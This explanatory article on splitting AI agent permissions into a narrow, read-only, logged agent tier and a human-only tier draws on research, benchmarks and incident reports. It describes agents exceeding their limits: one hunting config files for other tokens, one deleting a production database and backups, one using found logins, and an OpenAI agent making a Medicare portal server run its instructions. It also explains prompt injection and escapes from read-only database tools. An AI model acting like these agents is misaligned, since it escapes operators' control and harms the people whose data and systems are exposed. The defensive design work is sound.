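# Least-privilege, read-only and logged access for AI agents, with a human-only tier above it

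## What an AI agent's permissions are and why to split them into two tiers

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling software tools. It might query a database, read a log, send an email or move money. How much it can do, and how much damage it can cause, depends on both its model and its permissions, which are the operations other software will perform at its request. A cautious approach splits these permissions into two tiers. The agent gets a narrow set, read-only where possible, and every action it takes is logged. Only people hold the remaining permissions, including the power to expand the agent's.

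In an invented example, a manager at an online shop asks its support agent why refunds failed last week. To answer, the agent needs three of the database's 40 tables (orders, payments and refunds) and seven days of error logs. It may investigate as it likes within those tables and logs. When it finds the fault and proposes reissuing 12 refunds, worth $640 in total, only a person may authorise them.

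### How a tool call works

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model uses tools. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with the name of each and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, that contains the tool's name and its arguments, such as a query to run. The developer's code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model produces an answer or stops for some other reason. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead of the developer's code.

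When the shop's agent looks up a failed refund, the model writes a query, and the shop's software sends it to the database with a credential, which is a secret or token that proves an identity or a set of permissions. The database receives none of the conversation and runs the query if the credential covers it. The most basic credential is a fixed key, which works for anyone who has it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), points out that a service relying on such a key cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. Better credentials carry a scope, which defines the operations, resources, data and period that a permission covers. Even these usually don't specify the task, so a scope such as "files.read" lets its holder read files for any purpose.

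Surapani and colleagues conclude that the model's choice of a tool is only a proposal, and that the surrounding system has to decide whether to allow it. They apply this to reads as well as writes. The software that allows or refuses each call, known as the enforcement point, is outside the model.

It also matters whose permissions the agent is using. In security engineering, a principal is a person, agent or service that can hold permissions and be held accountable for their use. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "the unit of accountability in a computer system" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The shop could make its agent a separate principal, or it could save an afternoon's work by lending the agent a support worker's login.

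That login may well open all 40 tables. The shop accepts this because the worker is a person who could lose their job for misusing it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that wide delegated authority is tolerable in people in large part because of their professional judgement, their reputation and the prospect of penalties, all of which an agent lacks. Permissions that were safe enough for an employee are therefore a poor guide to what is safe for an agent.

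### Four principles from 1975

People worried about programs with too much access long before language models existed. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, written when the pressing problem was many users sharing one computer, gave eight design principles. Four of them are the most relevant to an AI agent's permissions.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. The shop's agent, for example, should have access to three tables rather than 40.

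Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, an agent should have access only to what it has been given permission to use. If the shop forgets to grant access to a table the agent needs, the agent gets a refusal and someone hears about it the same day. The alternative is to allow everything except a list of exceptions. When the shop leaves a table off that list by mistake, the agent reads it and nobody finds out, because everything appears to work.

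Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies, gives an example of the same flaw, in which an attacker exploits a support agent's stored authorisations and then moves on to the agents that handle refunds.

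Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, as a bank deposit box does. If different people or programs hold the keys, a single accident or deception cannot open the box. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all of these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look.

The same tutorial describes how to determine whether a user named O'Hara could get access to a certain file. Checking O'Hara's current access is not enough. One must also check whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may edit that list, and so on upwards. Least privilege therefore does little to restrict an agent unless someone other than the agent controls its permissions. A support agent with access to three tables, for example, effectively has access to all 40 if it can edit its own permission file.

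### The two tiers and the rule between them

The agent tier consists of the permissions an agent can use without asking anyone. The human tier consists of the powers reserved for people, above all the power to widen the agent's scope. Widening means adding to that scope, and only people may do it. Narrowing means reducing it, and software may do that too, the agent included. This leaves the agent with three moves: it can use what it has, give some of it up, or ask for more. Asking changes nothing by itself. In the invented refund case the steps fall out like this:

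| Step | What the step requires | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Read the orders, payments and refunds tables | Read access to 3 of 40 tables | Agent |
| Read the error logs | Read access to 7 days of logs | Agent |
| Explain the fault and list 12 refunds to reissue | No further access | Agent |
| Give up the logs once the fault is clear | Nothing, since this narrows the scope | Agent |
| Ask for a fourth table | Nothing, since a request grants no access | Agent |
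| Grant the fourth table | Power to widen the agent's scope | Human |
| Authorise the 12 refunds, $640 in total | Authority to pay out money | Human |

The manager can issue the refunds herself or give the agent a just-in-time permission for exactly those 12 payments. A just-in-time permission starts when the need arises and lapses after a set time or use. She should avoid giving the agent a standing permission to issue refunds, which stays in force until somebody remembers to remove it.

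The rule that joins the tiers fits in one line of set notation. Write P(t) for the set of permissions the agent can use at step t, and G(t) for whatever people grant it between that step and the next. Then:

P(t+1) ⊆ P(t) ∪ G(t)

If no human has acted, G(t) is empty, and what remains is:

P(t+1) ⊆ P(t)

The rule means that anything the agent can do at the next step, it could already do at this one. Usually the two sets of permissions are equal. It follows that in any run where nobody intervenes, P(n) ⊆ P(0) for every n. This is useful in practice because whoever sets up the agent can work out its blast radius, the most harm it could do with the permissions it holds, from the starting set alone, without predicting what the model will do along the way. The calculation must cover combinations of permissions, because permission to read customer records and permission to send email may each look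 harmless, but together they would let the agent leak those records.

P needs a careful definition because it is easy to leave things out. Suppose the shop defines the log permission as "the last seven days", counted back from whenever the agent looks. Every midnight, the agent gains access to a new day of logs with no human involved. Fixed dates avoid this. A grant of "all tables in this folder" has the same defect, because it grows whenever a developer adds a table.

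P also has to include any access the agent has in practice, even if nobody wrote it down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a logged incident in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Any working token in those files belonged in P from the start. So does anything the agent can get done by handing a subtask to a second agent with wider permissions. Authority should narrow each time one party passes it on. Surapani and colleagues call this attenuation and class the opposite as privilege escalation.

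Researchers know this rule but have not studied it much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state from one task to the next, calls it "authority-monotonicity". The survey describes a design by Zhu and Wang that turns the user's expressed intent into a session policy, which can reduce the agent's authority but never expand it. But authority came up in only 72 of the 435 works surveyed, and the mechanisms in those works mostly grant and check permissions. Hardly any withdraw a permission or let it expire, so an agent can keep one long after the consent for it has lapsed.

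*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a looser alternative, in which a principal declares a ceiling on the agent's authority. That authority contracts when conditions deteriorate, for instance when a security control fails, and may recover up to the ceiling when conditions improve. Nobody has to restore log access by hand after a ten-minute outage. But the worst case is always the full ceiling, however few permissions the agent currently holds. If software cut the agent's access because it was behaving oddly, an attacker who can make things look normal again regains the old scope, whereas under the strict rule the cut holds until a person reviews it. The strict rule is probably little trouble for a company with one support agent. A company with thousands of agents and frequent outages may find that only the ceiling is workable, and it should then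 keep the ceiling small.

Neither version guarantees that the person who approves a request has thought about it. Reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, which is called approval fatigue, and an agent tier that is too restrictive will cause it.

### Why the cause of the harm hardly matters

Agents most often do harm by mistake. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side copies of a codebase. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, when the user may have meant only the local ones. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on how users consent to tool calls, cites a much worse case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call. No attacker was involved, and the agent's instructions explicitly prohibited destructive operations.

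In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a customer's complaint, and the agent may obey them as if they came from its user.

Finally, the model may pursue something its users did not want. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not then seeing models pursue goals of their own in practice, though it tests every release for this. Milder, related problems do occur. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but had approved neither the method nor the removal, which the assistant could not reverse. Whether to class this as a mistake or a misaligned goal is partly a matter of judgment.

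An access-control enforcement point compares an agent's proposed call with a set of permissions, regardless of why the agent proposed it. If the shop's agent has no permission to pay refunds, the payment fails whether the agent misread the manager, followed a planted instruction or had some purpose of its own. Nobody has to identify the cause first, which helps because the three can look identical from outside.

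This holds only for limits that the agent cannot get round. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from mistake-prevention, which guards against accidents but can be deliberately bypassed. A credential that cannot delete data provides protection, whereas an instruction not to delete anything is only mistake-prevention, and in the database case it failed even against an accident. Limits on access also cannot prevent harm within the scope they allow, so the shop's agent can still blame the wrong fault and the manager can still believe it.

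### The confused deputy

Prompt injection has a precursor in time-sharing systems. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

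The user had no right to touch the billing file, and the compiler had no bug in the usual sense. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its operators and whoever invoked it, and could not keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would then have had to supply a token for the billing file, which he didn't have.

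This confusion is harder to prevent in a language model, because instructions and data arrive in one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that the technology does not inherently distinguish between the two, and suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could rewrite Hardy's compiler to keep its two authorities separate, but they cannot count on doing the same inside a model. It is therefore safer to give the agent few permissions that an attacker could misuse.

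Suppose a customer of the invented shop writes in a complaint that staff have already approved a $500 refund and the assistant should now pay it. If the agent has a standing permission to issue refunds, it may follow the customer's instruction and send the money. With the tiers split, the agent can at most pass the request to a person. The complaint could still lead the agent to read other customers' orders, because the orders table is in its scope. The shop has yet to decide whether the agent needs every row and column of that table.

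## Working out the narrowest permissions a task needs

Giving the shop agent access to three tables and seven days of logs is a reasonable first draft, but it is still more than the job needs. The orders table includes customers' names and addresses, which have no bearing on why a refund failed, and its records go back years. Narrowing permissions takes a method, because people without one tend to grant whatever access stops the error messages.

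### From a list of tasks to a list of permissions

The first step is to list the tasks the agent is meant to do. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft, which sells software for managing permissions, advises companies to build each role (a named bundle of permissions) around the smallest meaningful unit of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams. "Find out why refunds failed" is narrow enough to use, but "help the support team" would justify access to nearly everything the support team can open.

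The next step is to write each permission in four parts: the operation, the resource, the data and the period. One line of the shop's list might let the agent read (the operation) the refunds table (the resource), but only the status, amount and error-code columns for refunds attempted last Monday to Sunday (the data), until six o'clock on Friday (the period). Leaving a part blank usually removes that limit, so the agent could read every row and column if the data were blank, or keep its access indefinitely if the period were blank.

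In keeping with fail-safe defaults, the list of permissions should start empty rather than as a cut-down copy of a support worker's role. The designer then goes through the task and adds the permissions each step uses. The shop's agent has to find the failed refunds, match them to payments and orders, and check the logs for errors at the same times. None of these steps requires delivery addresses. A trial run on a copy of the database, using an old fault whose cause is known, will show which permissions the designer missed. A person should review each refused call before adding a permission for it, since agents often request access they don't need.

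Finally, reading and acting belong in separate roles. Microsoft describes a common mistake. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix what it finds, and it grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. The shop can avoid this by creating one role for investigating refunds and another for issuing them, and never giving the agent the second.

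Microsoft also recommends checking roles in combination, since roles that are reasonable individually can together allow something nobody meant to authorise. An agent with a read-only role can still leak the data it reads.

### The intersection of user, agent and task

An agent usually works on somebody's behalf, so that person's permissions matter too. Let U be the set of things the user may do, A the set of things people have decided this agent may ever do, whoever is asking, and T the set of things the task needs. The effective permission, E, is whatever all three have in common:

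E = U ∩ A ∩ T

For the refund investigation, the sets might look like this. The counts are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | User (the manager) | Agent | Task | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables it may read, of 40 | 31 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Columns in those 3 tables, of 46 | 46 | 34 | 15 | 14 |
| Days of error logs | 90 | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| Refunds it may issue | Any up to $1,000 | None | 12, worth $640 | None |

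Taking the smallest number in each row isn't enough, as the second row shows. The manager included customers' email addresses in the task's list because she thought she might want to apologise to them. The agent's own limit excludes contact details, so the result is 14 columns, fewer than in any of the three sets. In the last row, the manager may issue refunds and the repair requires 12, but the agent's set contains none, so the $640 stays in the human tier.

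U prevents a junior employee from using the agent to read tables that the employee may not open, and A prevents the agent from inheriting everything its user can do. Michael Scott, Immuta's security chief, argues for the second limit in a Help Net Security interview, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He says agents find ways of doing things that nobody anticipated when granting the original permissions, so companies should trust agents less than the people they work for. His argument holds up even though Immuta sells data-access controls and gains if companies agree.

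*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for T. Suppose a company caps its agent's spending at $500 per transaction, and a user tells the agent to pay $100. The cap alone would let the agent pay $499.

The agent can reach a fourth table only if all three sets include it, so a mistake in one of them does limited damage. Even if somebody makes T far too broad, the agent cannot get beyond U ∩ A, which in the example is eight tables and 30 days of logs, assuming the manager may read all eight. If a person sets T, the shop can calculate the blast radius starting from E. If a model writes T for each task, the shop should start from U ∩ A, because an attacker who hijacks the model could have it ask for everything.

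### Three ways to find what a task needs

Most of the difficulty is in working out which permissions a task needs. A person can write the list, software can derive it from records of past runs, or a model can propose a new one for each task.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a study of authorisation for agents, uses the first method. For each task, a reviewed list sets out the permitted actions and resources, and the model cannot write or extend that list. This method is the easiest to audit because somebody can explain every line, but it is slow, and people don't foresee every task.

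Basing permissions on records of past runs takes less foresight, but a new agent has no records, and an agent may have used tools it didn't need. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied a simulated operations assistant with 47 tools. It often had to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. With full access, it used the command line in 31% of runs of this task, so anyone working from the records might well have kept that tool. When the researchers removed it, the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage and succeeded about as often. Removing the tool for reading those copies cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

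PRISM turns such removals into a method. It defines how necessary a tool is for a task as a difference between two probabilities, with the other available tools held fixed:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

Nobody can test every combination of tools, so the researchers made 512 trial runs on each of three benchmarks and trained a model to predict which combinations would be enough. The software then groups similar tasks into roles. For each role, it searches for a set of tools that can do the work while exposing as little as possible to an attacker. When a new task arrives, a classifier picks a role based on the task's description. If the classification is uncertain between two roles, the agent gets only the tools they share, and the user has to confirm anything more. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

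The results below compare PRISM with full access, handwritten policies and roles mined from call records, across 325 tasks and 160 tools. Blast radius here means the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the most useful starting point, which is a narrower meaning than elsewhere.

| Method | Tools per role or session | Tasks completed | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
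| Roles mined from call records | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Policies written by hand | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

PRISM cut the number of tools by 78.3%, and the small drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant. In a separate test with 486 prompt injections, agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of cases, compared with 58.2% under full access.

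These results are strong, but the researchers wrote the rival manual policies themselves, and a specialist might have done better. The tests used simulated services and four models from 2024. PRISM also chooses between whole tools, so it could determine that the shop's agent needs the database query tool, but not which 14 columns it needs.

The third way is to ask a model. When Luo and colleagues asked the agent's own model which tools a task needed, it was right 72% of the time with one or two tools missing and 65% with most of them missing. This was more accurate than counting past calls (67% and 55%) but much less accurate than PRISM's experiments (89% and 81%).

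Sharma and colleagues use a model more cautiously. Their target is OAuth, the standard by which most websites let one program act for a user on another site. An OAuth scope typically covers an operation such as making transfers, without fixing the amount or the recipient. Their alternative, PAuth, treats the user's signed task as the permission. In their example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit-card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. It works in three steps:

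1. A language model on Chase's server translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software extracts the part that determines Chase's own call, which is a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four, provided the balance is over $1,000.
2. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, so the agent cannot alter it.
3. Chase accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi. If the agent asks for $301, or for $300 to somebody else, Chase asks the user first.

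In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that deviated from them. Sharma and colleagues built the benchmark for these tests themselves and assume that the user's request is unambiguous and that the user has read it carefully.

A scope derived this way is too narrow when the translation fails, in which case PAuth authorises nothing, or when the server cannot check a detail. If the user asks the agent to email the third address in a contacts file, the mail server cannot confirm which address that is, so it always asks for confirmation. The scope is too wide when the model interprets the request more broadly than the user meant. For example, "Reissue last week's refunds" could mean the 12 that failed or every refund that week. The researchers expect translation errors to cause extra questions far more often than wrongful approvals, because PAuth refuses by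 default. Refusing by default does not help when an error makes a wrong payment look like part of the task.

PAuth would suit the shop's repair better than its investigation. The manager could sign a task that lists the 12 refunds by account and amount, and the payment service could check each refund against that list. The investigation needs a broader scope because nobody can list in advance the queries that will reveal an unknown fault.

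### Why it isn't enough to tell the model to be frugal

It would be simpler to give the agent broad permissions and tell it to use as few as possible. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models with 720 requests in fields such as banking and healthcare. Each field had six tools for retrieving private data. The researchers first identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy a literal reading of each request, then divided the number of tools the agent called by the number in that set.

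With an ordinary prompt, the average was 1.72, and all seven models exceeded 1. In a typical case, a user asked for an update on their finances and the agent called five tools, including one that lists the user's cards, where the literal reading required only the checking balance. Precise requests produced almost no excess, while vague ones averaged about 2.7. The researchers then tried five changes to the prompt:

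| Instruction in the prompt | Tools called ÷ tools needed | Needed tools the agent called |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on this list (exactly those needed) | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly asked for | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data and follow least privilege | 1.18 | 86% |
| State what the user is asking for, then do only that | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question first if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

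Telling the agent to follow least privilege removed much of the excess, but the agent then missed 14% of the tools it needed. Asking a question scored badly on the last measure, partly because nobody in the benchmark answers it. Only the exact list worked well on both counts, and writing one requires knowing what the task needs. When the researchers added spare tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number. Permissions broader than the task needs therefore offer limited protection, even if the agent has no bad intentions.

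Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation from decision theory. If missing a needed tool is r times as bad as calling an unnecessary one, an agent that minimises its expected loss will call any tool whose probability of being needed is above 1/(1 + r). When r is 9, it will call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. They offer this as a way to interpret the results and do not claim to have found the mechanism inside the models. The standard of literal reading is strict, although human raters mostly agreed with it, judging 71% of a sample of excess calls unwanted and 12% wanted.

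Agents also choose tools that are more powerful than the job requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three with wider powers, and any of the six can do the job. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records, either through the normal HR system or by writing directly to the database. Calls to the ordinary tools run into temporary errors. A case counts against the agent if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. The worst model, Qwen3-8B, did this in 64.9% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

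The temporary errors account for much of this. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 35 scenarios after trying two ordinary tools. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all the scenarios on eight models. Qwen3-8B escalated early in 56.6% of cases with the errors, but used a powerful tool in only 8.1% without them. Some other rates were far lower than in the original study. Llama-3.1-8B's, for example, was 12.9% instead of 55.9%. The 30% figure is best read as a measure of how agents behave when errors occur, and the count of six models depends on the set-up.

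Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether instructions help. With no special prompt, Qwen3.5-397B escalated early in 38.4% of cases. An instruction to follow least privilege reduced this to 9.9%, and also labeling each tool with its privilege level reduced it to 2.9%. But this measure doesn't count the use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried each ordinary one, even though retrying any of them would have worked. The rate that counts every use of a powerful tool fell from 77.2% to 39.3%. On most models, labels without the instruction mainly delayed escalation.

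Training also helps, but after Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B specifically to prefer weaker tools, the model still chose over-privileged ones in 27% of cases. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered the rate of over-privileged choices slightly in one model and raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another.

Instructions and labels are easy to add and worth having, but an agent cannot misuse a tool it was never given. If two tools can do the same job, the agent should get only the weaker one.

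### Elastic least privilege

Fixed permissions don't suit an agent whose tasks vary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools, limited to that repository. But with only those two, it will fail if its next task is to repair a broken build.

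Under a proposal called elastic least privilege, the agent has a small baseline of permissions. The owner sets an envelope, the most the agent may hold without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the agent can lease extra permissions for short periods without asking anyone. Each minute of a lease uses up part of a budget that refills over time. When the lease ends or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline. A ceiling rules out certain permissions and combinations of permissions altogether.

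The cost per minute of the extra permissions is:

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of each permission, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already has. The main forbidden combination has three elements: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send information out. If the session has one of these, s is 1.5; if it has two, s is 3 and the system always refuses the third.

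In an illustrative simulation, an agent repairing a build leased permission to read the code, then leased permission to write once it had found the fault. The two leases used 93 units, whereas leasing both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset would have used 240. In a second run, the agent received a hidden instruction to gather private code and publish it. It got read access to eight private repositories before it had too few units left for another, and the ceiling blocked publication throughout. The researchers chose the numbers to make the design easy to follow, and they do not present the simulation as evidence that the design works.

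The proposal breaks the strict rule that only people may widen an agent's scope, unless the whole envelope counts as permission the agent already has. In that case, the shop would have to calculate the blast radius from the whole envelope. The budget limits how long an agent holds extra permissions, but the researchers acknowledge that a leak can take seconds. They also hope agents will use permissions sparingly when they can see how much of the budget each one takes up. The later experiment with labelled tools only partly supports this, though it had no budget to enforce.

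The ceiling seems the most useful part for the shop. If its agent reads customers' complaints as well as their orders, it already has untrusted text and sensitive data, so the system would not let it issue refunds in that session, whatever its budget.

### Do narrow scopes stop agents from doing useful work?

The main objection to narrow scopes is that they cause false refusals, which block calls the task needed. PRISM's results suggest that the harm depends more on how people choose the scope than on how narrow it is. Roles mined from call records contained more than twice as many tools as PRISM's roles, yet agents using them had a task completion rate 14 percentage points lower, because the mining discarded tools that were rarely used but essential. In a few scenarios, adding tools lowered the success rate by giving the agent more ways to go wrong.

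However, benchmarks probably make narrow scopes look more effective than they would be in practice, because the tasks are known in advance. Luo and colleagues warn that if many new kinds of task appear and nobody updates the roles, agents will fail more often and users will get more confirmation requests. PRISM also did worse on the benchmark with the most tools, where agents completed 71.3% of tasks.

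Companies seem reluctant to set narrow scopes. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Three in four organisations had experienced an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, but only a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control.

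Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, blames the difficulty of defining what a new agent should be allowed to do, and says "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". Companies plan to tighten permissions once they understand the agent better, but rarely do. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to one another, so it would benefit if companies decided they needed firmer limits. The survey results don't show how often narrow scopes break useful work. Respondents could name only two controls, so some who didn't name narrow scopes may still use them.

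Nandakumara's explanation is still plausible, because the person who sets a scope faces the same imbalance as the model in Zhang and colleagues' account. Every false refusal brings a complaint, but an unnecessary permission goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. One remedy is to make refusals quick to correct. If the manager can add a fourth table in two minutes, the shop loses little by starting with three.

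## Making read-only access safe

The shop's investigation role grants only read permissions, but it may still allow harm. A supposedly read-only tool may accept writes, and an agent that really can only read may still do harm with what it finds. Michelle Drolet, who runs the security firm Towerwall, is right in SC Media that agents that can write, send or delete can do more damage, but she goes too far when she writes that database tools which can only read "are not a problem".

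The term needs a definition. Let s be the state of every system outside the agent, and c(s) the state after a tool call c. Access is strictly read-only if, for every call it permits and every starting state:

c(s) = s

Almost no access meets this standard, since even a simple query uses processor time and usually leaves a line in a log. A more practical test is whether any permitted call can change something that other people or programs rely on. The test covers calls the agent has no reason to make, because a hijacked agent may make them.

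### Where to set the limit

The shop could try to make its agent's access read-only in five places:

| Place | What stops a write | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Nothing, unless the model heeds the description | The tool can do more than the description mentions |
| Tool code | The tool checks or restricts each query | A query gets past the check |
| Database role (an account with its own list of rights) | The database refuses operations outside those rights | Somebody gives the role too many rights |
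| Read replica (a copy that accepts no changes of its own) | The copy rejects the write | The copy contains the same private data |
| Network | A firewall blocks connections to other systems | Reads and writes can use the same permitted connection |

A tool's database permissions depend only on the credential it logs in with, so describing the tool to the model as "read-only order lookup" does not restrict its access. If the credential can delete orders, only the tool's code prevents the agent from deleting them.

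Such code has failed before. Anthropic used to offer a tool that connected agents to PostgreSQL, a database, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. Before each query, the tool opened a read-only transaction, a mode in which PostgreSQL rejects changes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that one request could contain several statements, and that an early statement could end the transaction, allowing later ones to write or delete data. The fix was to accept only one statement per request and discard the connection afterwards.

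Another researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the tool's release in November 2024. Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the project in May 2025, but the package that people installed stayed unpatched. In August, people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

The problem affects several tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, disclosed two flaws in its PostgreSQL tool in 2026. One came from an incomplete list of forbidden inputs and could allow changes to data, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-85787*. The other could let an attacker run commands on the machine hosting the database, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026). A third-party tool listed in OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* relied on checking how a query began. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, a secondhand account on a vendor's blog, reports that the security tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways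 around the read-only restrictions of 14 such tools in July 2026.

More careful checking helps, but it can still leave gaps. *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check*, an anonymous review of several tools, approved of the design of only one, which analyses the grammar of each query. Forkast reports that this tool, Postgres MCP Pro, also had a gap that let a query read files on the database server.

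All these checks rely on predicting what a query will do from its text. With a database role, the database checks each operation against the role's rights when it runs the operation, so no prediction is needed. AWS (2026) calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the strongest control, and Datadog Security Labs recommends one whatever tool a company uses. The shop should start with such a role. A replica is a good second barrier, and checks in the tool's code are still worth having because they catch mistakes early.

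### Reads with side effects

A read-only role can still change data by calling a stored function. Many databases contain these small programs, which a query can call by name, and some run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's. If an administrator wrote such a function to look up a refund and mark it as reviewed, the agent could change the refunds table by calling it. PostgreSQL lets every role call new functions by default, so the shop has to withdraw that right and allow only functions that somebody has read.

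An agent limited to GET requests, the kind a browser sends to open a web page, can still change things. By convention, these requests only fetch information, but websites don't have to follow the convention. Some links confirm an appointment or cancel a subscription as soon as anyone opens them, so an agent could cancel something just by following the links in an email to see where they lead.

A slow query can also do harm. Suppose the shop has taken 1,400 orders a week for three years, or about 218,000 orders, each with one payment. If the agent omits the condition that matches payments to orders, the database will start pairing every order with every payment, which makes about 48 billion pairs. The query changes no data, but customers may be unable to check out while the server is busy. A query timeout limits the damage, and running the agent's queries on a replica keeps most of the load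 off the live system.

### What an agent can do with what it reads

Passwords and access tokens are the most dangerous things an agent can read, because they can give it access beyond its own permissions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, citing the New York Times, describes an OpenAI agent that used login credentials from the internet to retrieve information from the US Census Bureau. The harm was slight because the information was public, but it would have been greater if the login had opened private records.

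To work out what an agent can read and do, the shop has to follow such chains to the end. It starts with everything the agent can read and adds the permissions of any credentials found there. Then it checks what those permissions let the agent read, and repeats these steps until nothing new turns up. Suppose a developer set the error logs to record whole requests to the payment service, including the secret key. An agent that can read those logs and connect to the payment service can issue refunds, although nobody gave it permission to. The shop should remove secrets from the logs before the agent sees them, and cancel any key it finds there.

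Records that are harmless separately can become sensitive when combined. Suppose 90 of the invented shop's customers asked for refunds last week, and the agent can see the day, product and payment method for each refund, but no names. With 7 days, 500 products and 4 payment methods, there are 14,000 possible combinations. If refunds were spread evenly across them, the chance that no other refund shared a given refund's combination would be (1 − 1/14,000)^89, or about 99%. The real chance is lower because refunds cluster around popular products, but a neighbour who saw these records and knew what somebody had bought and when they returned it could often pick out that person's refund and learn the amount.

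Checking each call separately doesn't catch this, since every query looks harmless on its own. Surapani and colleagues count aggregation limits, which cap how much an agent can assemble over many calls, among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. For now, the most dependable remedy is probably to restrict the agent to a set of data small enough that all of it together reveals little.

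Access can also cause harm when the data isn't sensitive. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Anyone can use the portal's reporting tool without logging in, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through this tool. It read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or credentials.

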